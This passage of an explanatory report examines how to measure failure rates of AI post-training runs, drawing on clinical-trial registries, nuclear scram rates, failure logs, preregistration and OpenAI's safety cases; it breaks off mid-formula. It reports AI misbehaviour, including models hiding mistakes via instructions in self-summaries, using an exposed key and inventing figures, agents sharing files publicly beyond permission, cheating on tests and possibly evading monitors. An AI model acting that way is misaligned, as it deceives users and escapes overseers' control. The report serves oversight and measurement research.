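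These figures show that many more researchers registered their trials once publication depended on it, but not what share of all trials they registered, since nobody had a full count of the trials under way. By July 2024 the registry held more than 500,000 studies, most of which the law does not require researchers to register.

Some companies registered trials while disclosing as little as possible. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries gave a vague description such as "investigational drug" instead of a specific drug name. By October, after the deadline had passed and the entries had drawn closer attention, only one of its 184 entries was still vague. But the field for a trial's main measure of success was optional, and companies left it blank in 24% of the 2,670 trials they registered between May and October. Novartis filled it in for eight of its 239 trials. A run registry would probably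 get better data from mandatory fields with fixed choices than from free-text fields.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) shows the value of a complete list. It compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the articles published about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, and 11 appeared in articles that, in Turner and colleagues' opinion, conveyed a positive result. As a result, 94% of the 51 published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 positive. The published articles also overstated the drugs' average effect by 32%.

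Turner and colleagues took their total number of trials from FDA files, not a public registry. A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must submit the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the bad ones. Because this requirement is tied to seeking approval, files on approved drugs contain little about drugs that companies abandoned. If AI developers had to disclose every run behind a released model, the resulting failure rate would likewise cover only projects that led to a release.

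Articles reported negative trials more accurately for newer drugs. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Articles accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs in the same analysis. Registration may have contributed, but the newer group included only 15 negative trials, and Congress had also introduced a requirement to report results. Five negative trials of one of the four drugs, vilazodone, remained unpublished. The paper's list of trials gives no registry number for any of the five, but it does for both of the drug's positive trials.

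### When the outcome never arrives

Getting researchers to register clinical trials has proved easier than getting them to post the results. US law now requires the organizers of many trials to post results within a year of finishing the main measurements. In 2026, an FDA review found no posted results for 29.6% of studies past their deadline, excluding the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of medical devices, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026). On March 30, the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results.

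Reporting had been poor for years. *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* summarizes an earlier investigation that found no results for 1,506 (32%) of about 4,768 studies that should have posted them. Researchers had reported on time in 44.7% of cases. The two investigations may not have covered comparable sets of studies, so the drop from 32% to 29.6% is weak evidence of progress.

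Organizers who ignored the duty were unlikely to be penalized. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2013, but had imposed no civil fines. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research by Jones and colleagues showing that some organizers had deliberately left completed trials marked as "ongoing", which kept the trials from appearing late. A run registry could prevent this by setting the deadline from the planned end date, whatever status the developer reports.

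If developers left out the same share of outcomes as trial organizers do, the registry would still narrow the failure rate to a range about 30 percentage points wide. The true failure rate might well be near the top of that range, because developers, like drug companies, have more reason to withhold bad results than good ones.

### What would carry over to AI

The journals' policy worked largely because researchers had to decide whether to register a trial before they knew its results. A team starting a trial cannot tell whether the trial will succeed, but it knows that a major journal will refuse the article unless the trial is registered at the start. Trials that later fail are therefore already in the registry.

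Governments or large customers could do the same for AI by accepting a model only if the developer had registered the training run that produced it before the run began. A developer that launched 40 runs without knowing which would succeed would have to register all 40. The rule would also cover projects like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI reportedly shelved. OpenAI would have had to register that model's runs while it still hoped to sell the model, whereas a duty to register just before release might never have applied.

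The main weakness of a registry is that a developer can repeat a training run much more easily than a drug company can repeat a trial. A repeat trial needs new patients and often takes years, whereas some post-training runs take about a day. Repeat runs can also be reliable, as the coding-agent runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* were. A developer could therefore start 40 runs without registering them, find the recipe that worked, register that recipe and run it again. The registry would show one run and one success. The cost of running everything twice would be a stronger deterrent for the largest runs, so the registry's count would probably be more complete for them than for small experiments.

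Journals also have little power over a company that doesn't need to publish. McKernon and colleagues' plan to make business customers check the registry is better suited to such companies, though it would not affect a model the developer keeps for its own use.

Fears about the burden of registering runs may be easier to answer. Laine and colleagues note that many researchers and sponsors expected registering clinical trials to be a lot of work and to stifle competition, yet they registered in large numbers. Training software can fill in an entry in seconds. The competitive risk is harder to compare with that of clinical trials, because a list of runs could reveal how fast a developer is working and how much computing it is devoting to a new model, even if the list used code names.

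The patients in a clinical trial, the doctors who treat them, and the ethics board that reviews the plan all know about the trial. ClinicalTrials.gov staff confirm the ethics review before they accept an entry. A training run may leave no trace outside the developer and its cloud provider, so outsiders would probably never learn of an unregistered run unless an auditor compared the registry with the developer's job records.

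## What would a standard failure log have to record?

A run registry would show only how many runs developers started and, in a word or two, how each one ended. To record what went wrong, and whether the model had been good earlier in the run, developers would also have to keep a failure log in a fixed format. No developer appears to publish one for all its post-training runs, so the format below is adapted from disclosure proposals, public training diaries, incident reports and statistics on nuclear reactors.

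### The fields

The training software would open an entry when a run starts. Successful runs need entries too, because a feature that half the failed runs share may be just as common among the successful ones.

| Field | What the developer enters | Question about reward hacking that it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier and parent | The run's number, and the number of the run whose checkpoint it started from | Do several hacked runs descend from one bad start? |
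| Training method | Type of reward, algorithm and software version | Is hacking rarer when a program checks the answers than when a reward model scores them? |
| Scale band | A range for the model's size and the computing used, such as 10 to 100 billion parameters | Do larger models hack more often? |
| Planned and actual length | Training steps and processor-hours | Does hacking appear only after long training? |
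| Reason for stopping | Reached its planned end, cut from a sweep, crashed, or stopped because of a suspected fault | Did the run last long enough for hacking to appear? |
| Kind of failure | One main label and any secondary labels, with "unknown" allowed | What share of failures is due to hacking? |
| Detection | The checks that ran and how often, which of them found the fault, and at what step and date | Do developers notice hacking early enough to stop it? |
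| Last acceptable checkpoint | The last saved copy from before the fault began that passed the developer's tests, or "none found", or "not tested" | Did the model reach a reasonable policy before it started hacking? |
| Next action | Kept an earlier checkpoint, restarted with changes, or gave up | Did hacking cost some computing time or the whole project? |

A failure log needs separate fields for why a run stopped and what kind of failure occurred. A run can reach its planned end and still produce a model that has learned to hack its reward, and a developer may stop a run that is going well because another team needs the processors.

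The last acceptable checkpoint matters most to the dispute over timing. Suppose two runs of 10,000 steps both end in reward hacking. In one, hacking begins at step 7,000 and the checkpoint from step 6,000 passes every test. In the other, hacking begins at step 500 and no earlier checkpoint is acceptable. A log with only a "reward hacking" label would not distinguish the two runs, even though the first supports the view that hacking mostly wastes computing time and the second supports the worry that it can prevent a model from learning the task at all.

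This field also takes the most work to fill in, because the developer has to estimate when the fault began and then test the copies from before that point. If the log had no "not tested" option, many teams would probably write "none found" without looking, and hacking would appear more destructive than it is.

A developer could also log how often the model succeeded at the training tasks before the run began, to test the worry about tasks well beyond the pretrained model's abilities. If the worry is justified, runs with no acceptable checkpoint should be much more common when the initial success rate was near zero.

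### Disclosure lists and public diaries

In a survey of more than 250 papers on RLHF, Casper and colleagues (2023) proposed a list of what developers should disclose. It covers how developers chose and trained the people who gave feedback, what kind of feedback those people gave, how developers fitted and tested the reward model, and how they tested the final policy. It also includes audits, the failures developers expect, and their plans for monitoring the model after release. An outsider could use this information to judge whether a training process was risky. But the list covers the process behind one model, so a developer could complete it without mentioning the runs it abandoned.

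Public training logbooks record more of the problems that occur during training. In 2022, Meta released the logbook for OPT-175B, its 175-billion-parameter language model. Engineers noted crashes, restarts and changes of settings as they happened, and Meta's paper on the model reports at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware failures in about two months. When training diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. The logbook covers pretraining. It is written in free text, so readers have to classify each event themselves. The training could also count as one run or many, because under the registry rules suggested earlier, each change of learning rate would start a new entry.

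More recent open projects have published more. The Allen Institute for AI releases intermediate checkpoints and training curves for its OLMo models. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, publishes pages on its experiments, including those that did not work. Saved checkpoints are particularly useful because outsiders can test them for faults that nobody was looking for at the time. But these teams chose to work in public, so their failure rates may differ from those of a company racing to release a product.

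### OpenAI's misalignment reports

OpenAI published the newest format, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, 2026, along with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior. OpenAI defines misalignment as behavior inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Metro Libre's *OpenAI desvela seis nuevos casos de desajuste* notes that a case can merit disclosure without causing harm or being part of a wider pattern.

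Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it and place it on one of three tracks:

- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If it is complex, for example because it affects another company, there is no fixed deadline.

Each OpenAI report describes what happened, any harm, how the company discovered the behavior and how it will respond, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Two of the six cases involve summaries that a model writes for itself when a task is too long to handle in one go. The dates below come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* and TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*.

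| What the model did | Detail |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model wrote instructions into its summaries to disregard its normal constraints | 27 instances |
| GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into its summaries to hide mistakes from users | During a reinforcement learning run that ended on May 30, 2026 |
| A model used someone's exposed access key without permission while looking for earnings figures | It did not find the figures and made them up |
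| A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source | October 2025 |
| Models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board | They were looking for missing input files |
| A group of agents shared files through a public website although the task allowed only local files | April 2026 |

The GPT-5.6 Sol case comes closest to a failure log entry. A monitoring system discovered the behavior on July 9, 40 days after the run ended, and found it in 2.15% of the model's summaries. OpenAI believes misleading answers had earned higher rewards during training, so this was probably reward hacking. To be useful in the dispute over timing, the entry would also need the step at which the instructions first appeared and the last good checkpoint without them.

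Yet the run did produce an acceptable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which became OpenAI's flagship. A log must therefore let developers record a fault without classifying the run as a failure. Otherwise they will either conceal hacking in models they ship or count usable models as failures.

OpenAI warned that its reports of AI misbehavior "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models." It also called them an initial set, not a full account of known cases, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Even a complete set would lack the number of runs OpenAI had checked for the same behavior, which is needed to calculate a rate.

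OpenAI hopes the framework will be a first step toward an industry standard and plans to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. If that happens, adding a run number and the number of runs checked to each report would be a small change.

### Building a rate from the entries

Nuclear power offers a well-tested way of turning entries into a rate. US plants report how often a reactor has an unplanned scram, a rapid shutdown that stops the nuclear chain reaction. A plant that ran all year had more opportunities for a scram than one that spent months under repair, so the plants adjust for operating time. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) gives the formula:

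rate = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / critical hours in the last four quarters

Critical hours are hours in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction, and a reactor at about 80% availability has 7,000 of them in a year. In the guideline's example, a reactor with two scrams in 7,456 critical hours has a rate of 1.9 per 7,000 critical hours. Three quarters later, it has six scrams in 8,183 hours, and its rate is 5.1. The regulator gives extra attention to any reactor with a rate above 3.0.

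Most of the guidance concerns what to count. Plants count both automatic and manual scrams. They leave out scrams planned as part of a test, but include unintended ones that happen during a risky procedure, even if everybody knew a scram was likely. The same distinction would work for training. A log would leave out weak runs cut from a sweep as planned, but include a risky experiment that collapsed, even if its engineers had thought that likely.

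Small differences in wording can undermine comparisons. *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* (2024), a form for plants to fill in from Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, uses the same formula, but its line for the count specifies automatic trips. A plant that took that line literally would leave out shutdowns its operators began by hand, so its rate would look better than an identical U.S. plant's.

For post-training, the obvious equivalent of reactor hours is processor-hours. But dividing by processor-hours can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example:

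| | Small runs | Large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 100 | 10 |
| Processor-hours per run | 1,500 | 9,000 |
| Failed runs | 20 | 3 |
| Share of runs that failed | 20% | 30% |
| Failures per 10,000 processor-hours | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The large runs fail more often, but they look four times as reliable per processor-hour. This is less of a problem for reactor operators, because a reactor can shut down and restart many times, whereas a training run normally ends once. Processor-hours are a sensible denominator for crashes, since a longer run on more machines has more chances to crash. To show how often runs fail to produce an acceptable model, developers should instead report the share of runs that fail, separately for each scale band.

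Three failures in ten runs is also weak evidence, compatible by a standard statistical method with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. US nuclear plants show "N/A" instead of a rate when a reactor has had fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the last four quarters, because a small denominator can produce misleadingly high values. They still report the scrams and the hours. Developers could likewise publish the counts, but no percentage, for a scale band with few runs.

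Reward hacking needs a further adjustment, because it may take time to appear. Imagine that a developer starts 40 runs and four begin hacking in the first half of training. At the halfway point it stops 16 others to save money, and four of the remaining 20 begin hacking in the second half. Eight hacked runs out of 40 is 20%. But the 16 stopped runs never had the chance to hack in the second half. The risk was 4/40 = 10% in the first half and 4/20 = 20% in the second, so the risk for a run that trained to the end was

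1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

This method assumes that the 16 stopped runs were as prone to hacking as those that continued. If the developer stopped them because their answers had begun to look odd, the true figure is probably higher than 28%. The calculation therefore requires the reason for stopping as well as the length of each run.

### When two people classify the same run differently

An AI evaluation's result can depend heavily on the rule for classifying a model's behavior. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate how long a task it could complete half the time (METR, 2026). The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR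 treated the cheating (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR considered neither figure a reliable measure of what the model could do.

People who label failed runs would face similar choices. The collapsed run in *LEGO-RL* had an unexplained software mismatch, so one person might reasonably label it "infrastructure" and another "collapse".

A high level of overall agreement can hide such disputes when the failure in question is rare. Say that two people label the same 100 runs and each finds ten cases of reward hacking, but only three of those cases are the same. They agree on 86 of the 100 runs, which sounds respectable. But of the 17 runs that at least one of them called hacking, they agree on just three. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement by chance:

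κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two people each label 10 of the same 100 runs as hacking, and their labels agree on 86 runs. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on 82 runs on average, so Cohen's κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both would still report that 10% of runs ended in hacking. Their disagreement might not matter much for the overall rate, but it would seriously undermine any attempt to find out what hacked runs have in common.

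Developers could label failures more consistently by recording what they saw before recording why they think it happened. "Reward rose while the separate test score fell" is easier to agree on than "reward hacking". Two people could also label a random sample of runs independently, and the developer could publish how often they agreed on each kind of failure.

### Faults that nobody notices

A labeling rule can't help with a fault that nobody has noticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for post-training. TRL was supposed to use a separate ratio for each token when correcting the KL term, which measures drift from the starting model, but with one setting it used the average over the whole answer. The training curves looked normal and the benchmark scores were plausible. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code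 with the published specification of another model, and nobody knows how many runs it affected.

The log should therefore include the software version. When someone discovers a bug like this one, the developer can look up every run that used the faulty code, including those recorded as successes, and add a correction. Whether those runs count as failures should depend on how their models turned out, since a wrong formula doesn't necessarily ruin the result.

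Bajaj also proposes a scale for detection. A failure is "immediate" if an alert goes off within minutes and "delayed" if someone discovers it within hours or days. It is "silent" if it is found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, usually weeks or months later. Among 36 failures of AI systems in public use with verifiable records, Bajaj classed 53% as silent. That figure can't be applied to training runs, and it leaves out any failure that is still undiscovered. But the scale would fit easily into the detection field, and a developer that recorded no silent failures would probably not be looking hard enough for them.

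Better monitoring creates a different problem, because it raises the recorded failure rate even if training is becoming more reliable. Leaving false alarms aside,

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases detected

Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 runs end in reward hacking one year and its monitors catch 30% of them, so the log shows six cases. The next year, ten of 100 runs end in reward hacking, but improved monitors catch 80% of them and the log shows eight. The recorded rate has risen by a third even though the true rate has halved. A competitor with poor enough monitors would record fewer cases than this developer did in either year.

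A falling rate is also hard to interpret. The same monitoring system found hidden instructions in 2.15% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 0.27% of those by GPT-6 Astra, a later model. The drop may reflect better training by OpenAI. But METR warned, in comments that The Decoder quotes, that it might become more worried if future models showed much less undesirable behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection.

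A developer could separate these explanations by running its new monitor on saved answers from earlier runs, so that every year's figure depends on the same test. Researchers already plant loopholes in training tasks to study reward hacking, and a developer could estimate the share of cases it detects by planting some in a few test runs without telling the people who monitor them. If they caught eight of ten planted cases, the developer could divide its recorded rate by 0.8. Real hacking is probably subtler than a planted loophole, so the corrected figure would still be too low.

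Entries would also have to stay open to updates after training ends. If OpenAI had closed its record of the GPT-5.6 Sol run on May 30, the record would have shown no hidden instructions.

### Entries that nobody wants to write

The people who know most about a failed run are often responsible for it. They may worry that recording the failure will hurt their reputation or their next request for computing time, and lawyers could later use the log as evidence in court. An engineer whose run was going badly can write "stopped as planned" instead of "failed" without lying.

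Counting failures can also change how people behave during a run. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, piloted an alternative to the scram rate at a group of plants, counting unplanned reactor shutdowns instead of scrams. One aim was to reduce "the potential for unintended consequences". An operator who knows that a scram will count against the plant might hesitate to shut down a reactor. Similarly, an engineer might let a doubtful training run continue to its planned end to avoid recording an early stop.

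Managers can also be selective about what they disclose. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Business Times, that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. Leaving out a repeat is defensible in a publication meant to inform people about new kinds of misbehavior, but it would be a serious error in a failure log, because every repeat counts toward the failure rate as much as the first case does.

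Developers could automate much of the log, which would leave engineers fewer decisions about what to record. The training software already has the run's number, parent, method, length and final status, and could copy them into the log. If nobody explained an early stop within, say, two weeks, the software would enter "stopped early, cause unknown". An engineer who wanted to hide a bad run would then have to write something false, which most people are more reluctant to do than leave a box empty.

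## Can a post-training run be preregistered?

A failure log relies on someone labelling each run honestly after seeing the result, and that person can often choose a milder label than "failed". Preregistration limits that freedom because the developer commits to a plan and a standard of success before training starts, and an outside body records the date. This is feasible for post-training, even though engineers often change runs midway. No developer appears to preregister all its runs, so the protocol below adapts practices from medicine and academic machine learning.

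### What the plan would fix

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write better programs. A short plan could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Reward sources | Automatic tests supply 90% of the reward, and a reward model that scores readability supplies the rest |
| Length | 2,000 steps, with a saved checkpoint every 100 |
| Stopping rule | Stop after two consecutive declines in the score on 500 separate problems |
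| Acceptable model | At least one checkpoint solves 45% of a further 1,000 problems, exploits loopholes in fewer than 1% of a reviewed sample of answers, and refuses dangerous requests as often as the starting model |
| Permitted changes | Resume after a crash; halve the learning rate once if the reward suddenly drops |

Developers could share parts of such a plan with outsiders. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies tell the public or trusted partners when they expect a frontier run to begin and end, how much compute they expect it to use, how capable they expect the model to become, and how they will monitor it. But a forecast isn't a criterion for success, because a developer may expect one score and accept a lower one.

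A bare list of runs lacks a criterion for judging them. In a registry, the developer would enter "acceptable model" or "model rejected" at the end of each run, and readers would have to trust its idea of acceptable. In the sweep by Chambon and colleagues, the failure rate was 17% or 52% depending on the standard, so a developer that chooses the standard afterwards can choose the lower figure.

It can also find a success where there is none. Imagine a run that improved nothing, and ten benchmarks that each have a 5% chance of showing a gain through noise. If the benchmarks are independent, the chance that at least one shows a gain is

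1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A developer that named one benchmark in advance would have only a 5% chance of a false success. Choosing among several benchmarks afterward raises that chance, but usually by less than if the scores were independent, because real benchmarks tend to rise and fall together.

Even with fixed data, the choice of what to predict can change how well a model appears to perform. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman gives the example of forecasting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, mostly because few posts get that many, while one that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation.

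A preregistered plan could settle whether a run failed, as GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests and was more deceptive about what it had done. OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If the plan for the final run had required the model to be at least as honest as its predecessor, that run would count as a failure even if a later run from the same base model succeeded.

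A plan would also help with the dispute over whether a model reached a reasonable policy before it started hacking its reward, because researchers on either side could otherwise stretch the word "reasonable" after seeing the checkpoints. In the example above, the model counts as having reached one if any checkpoint from before the hacking began meets the three conditions in the fourth row.

A preregistered plan can't include a test that nobody has thought of. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users might well have passed a preregistered standard, so the record would still need the dated corrections suggested for a registry.

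### What fixed outcomes did to medical trials

The best-known evidence that preregistration matters comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main result by which researchers judge a treatment. Among later trials, whose researchers had registered a primary outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 (8%) did.

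Nobody assigned trials to registration at random, so we can't tell from this before-and-after comparison how much of the fall was due to registration. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same decades, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the results.

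Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, which also supports their interpretation. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure at the end, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

A developer can judge a post-training run by many measures. Preregistration would make it choose them before seeing the results, which would probably raise the failure rate it reports. A company that preregistered alone would look worse than a competitor with identical training, so comparisons between companies would have to separate preregistered runs from the rest.

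### Attempts in machine learning

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), on natural language processing, describes the standard procedure. Researchers register their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that time-stamps them, follow the plan as closely as possible, and report any departures. The paper also notes that it is ambiguous whether anyone reviews the plan. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) drafted preregistration questions for different kinds of study and favoured having plans reviewed as registered reports.

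Under that system, a journal accepts or rejects a study before the experiments begin and publishes it whatever the result. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, add that early feedback should be especially welcome in machine learning because computing is expensive. A reviewer who spots a loophole in a reward could save a developer the whole cost of a run. Most of the other mechanisms for collecting failure statistics can't offer a benefit to the developer itself.

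NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried preregistration at workshops in 2020 and 2021. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, for the first workshop, and *The pre-registration workshop*, for the second, both say that researchers often omit negative results, so other groups unknowingly repeat the work. Authors presented a plan at the workshop and could later submit a paper with the results, good or bad, to a journal series. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless concludes that preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need flexibility.

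Hullman and her co-authors designed a form to allow for that flexibility. Researchers fill in the first part before training: the problem, the variables, how they will build the dataset, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. They fill in the second part, on the prediction method and training details, after training and tuning the model but before looking at the test data.

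Six PhD students tried the form on the task of predicting teenage depression from survey answers. Several needed reminders to be specific about their measure of success. When the researchers asked afterwards what they would have tried if the test score had been disappointing, half described steps that could have invalidated the result if not fully reported, such as adjusting the settings and rerunning the test. The researchers had just explained the purpose of preregistration to them, so a form alone will not stop engineers from doing the same under commercial pressure.

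The two-part form would transfer well to post-training. A developer could fix the acceptance tests first, use small runs to choose the reward and learning rate, and register those settings before the full run. It would have to hold back some of the test problems until the end, because engineers look at checkpoint scores during training and can tune the run to them.

Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* is closer to a shared system. He imagined a database of plans linked to a journal that would guarantee publication regardless of the result. Researchers could avoid repeating failed ideas, and automated researchers might one day read thousands of negative results that no human has time for. Scher still concluded that the database didn't seem like a very good idea, for these reasons among others:

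- A failed project is weak evidence against a method unless the researchers were competent, and checking that would take up reviewers' time.
- Private work would be missing.
- Some results are dangerous to publish, and conspicuous gaps in the database, or plans that never led to a paper, could point people towards them.
- It would need wide support from researchers, who might find negative results too costly to write up.

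Some of these objections are weaker when the goal is to estimate a failure rate. Runs that failed through incompetence belong in the count because they are a normal part of training. A developer could also record an outcome in a few words without writing a paper. The objection about private work is much stronger, because the largest developers do nearly all their post-training in private. Scher suggested cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results, but these would add published failures while the total number of runs remained unknown.

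The open project Marin routinely does something like preregistration. A researcher describes a planned experiment in a public GitHub issue, then submits the code that defines it. Other people can comment before the experiment starts and watch the training curves as it runs. Marin doesn't appear to publish a tally of failed experiments. Anyone could try to build one from the issues, but an issue may cover a single run or a whole sweep, and researchers don't have to state what result would count as failure. Much of the work also concerns pretraining, so even a careful tally would be only indirect evidence about post-training.

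### OpenAI's safety cases

The closest proposal to preregistration from a leading developer is about the dangers of training runs rather than their failures. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star".

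In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing describes how a case would proceed. The training team explains how it will keep the model aligned, contain it and monitor it. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new problem could invalidate the case, the team must be ready to pause every affected run.

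The guidelines also contain some limits like those in a preregistered plan. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. They should store transcripts of the model's actions where nobody can edit them. Mowshowitz's outline adds an analysis of earlier runs, which would require some of the same records as calculating a failure rate.

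| | Preregistered run | OpenAI's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the run produce the model its plan called for? | Is the run safe enough to start or continue? |
| Runs covered | Every run above a size threshold | Frontier reinforcement learning runs |
| Who sees the document | A registry or auditor | Senior leaders, internal oversight bodies and auditors |
| What outsiders learn | The outcome of every run, at least as a total | The findings of investigations into serious misalignment |

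A run that safely produced a useless model would satisfy a safety case, but one that probed the company's network would not, even if it hit its target score. A badly written preregistration might count the second run as a success. A developer could combine the two documents by adding a page to each safety case that states the run's planned length and defines an acceptable model. This would take little work compared with writing the safety case.

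OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on its frontier models on October 1, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By November 18, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These reviews could leave a useful internal record of which runs the company planned and what it expected of them, but outsiders would still need to know the outcomes.

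A later OpenAI proposal shows how hard it is to set a criterion that several companies can share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a predetermined capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Post-training is largely meant to produce such gains, so perplexity would be a poor definition of success for most runs.

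### When engineers change a run midway

The main objection to preregistration is that nobody can plan a training run in enough detail. Verma's search agent needed five versions before its entropy stabilized. The Marin team changed the data and the learning rate several times while training its 8-billion-parameter model, and explained the changes afterwards. If engineers had to follow their first plan to the end, they would waste compute on runs they knew how to fix.

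Bell and Kampman discuss a similar objection, that tuning is exploratory and therefore hard to predict. They answer that researchers can register how they will choose the settings, or do exploratory work first and keep it clearly separate from the final test. Medicine has a comparable solution in adaptive trials, which change midway according to rules the organizers wrote before they saw the data. The protocol might say, for example, that researchers will check the results after 200 patients and drop any dose that is doing worse than the placebo.

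Training plans could include rules of the same kind, such as permission to halve the learning rate in the earlier example. If engineers needed to make a change the plan didn't anticipate, they would log an amendment before resuming the run. The amendment would give the training step, the reason for the change, the new setting and the evaluation results they had already seen. The registry would link the amended run to the original and count the two as one attempt.

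What matters most is whether the amendment changes the training or the definition of success. A new learning rate may rescue a run, and the resulting model still has to pass the original tests. Lowering the required score from 45% to 40% rescues only the label. Suppose a developer preregisters 40 attempts, with these results:

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the original tests with no amendment | 12 |
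| Passed the original tests after amendments to the training | 10 |
| Passed only after the developer relaxed the tests | 3 |
| Never passed | 15 |

The failure rate is 15/40 = 37.5% by the developer's final standard and 18/40 = 45% by its original one. It is 28/40 = 70% if every run whose first plan did not work unaided counts as a failure. A reader can calculate all three rates if amendments are logged, but only the first from a list of final outcomes.

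Flexible plans can be abused. A developer could permit itself to change "any setting as needed", or define an acceptable model so loosely that almost every run passes. A registry could reject open-ended permissions and set a minimum standard for each type of run, such as beating the starting checkpoint on the task the model was trained for. It couldn't easily stop a developer from choosing easy targets that still meet the minimum, so published failure rates should come with a summary of how demanding the tests were.

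### Keeping the plan secret

Publishing a full plan would reveal the reward design to competitors. A cryptographic hash lets a developer keep the plan private and prove later that it had the plan on a certain date. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

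The developer would first write the plan and add a long random number, r. It would then calculate

h = SHA-256(plan + r)

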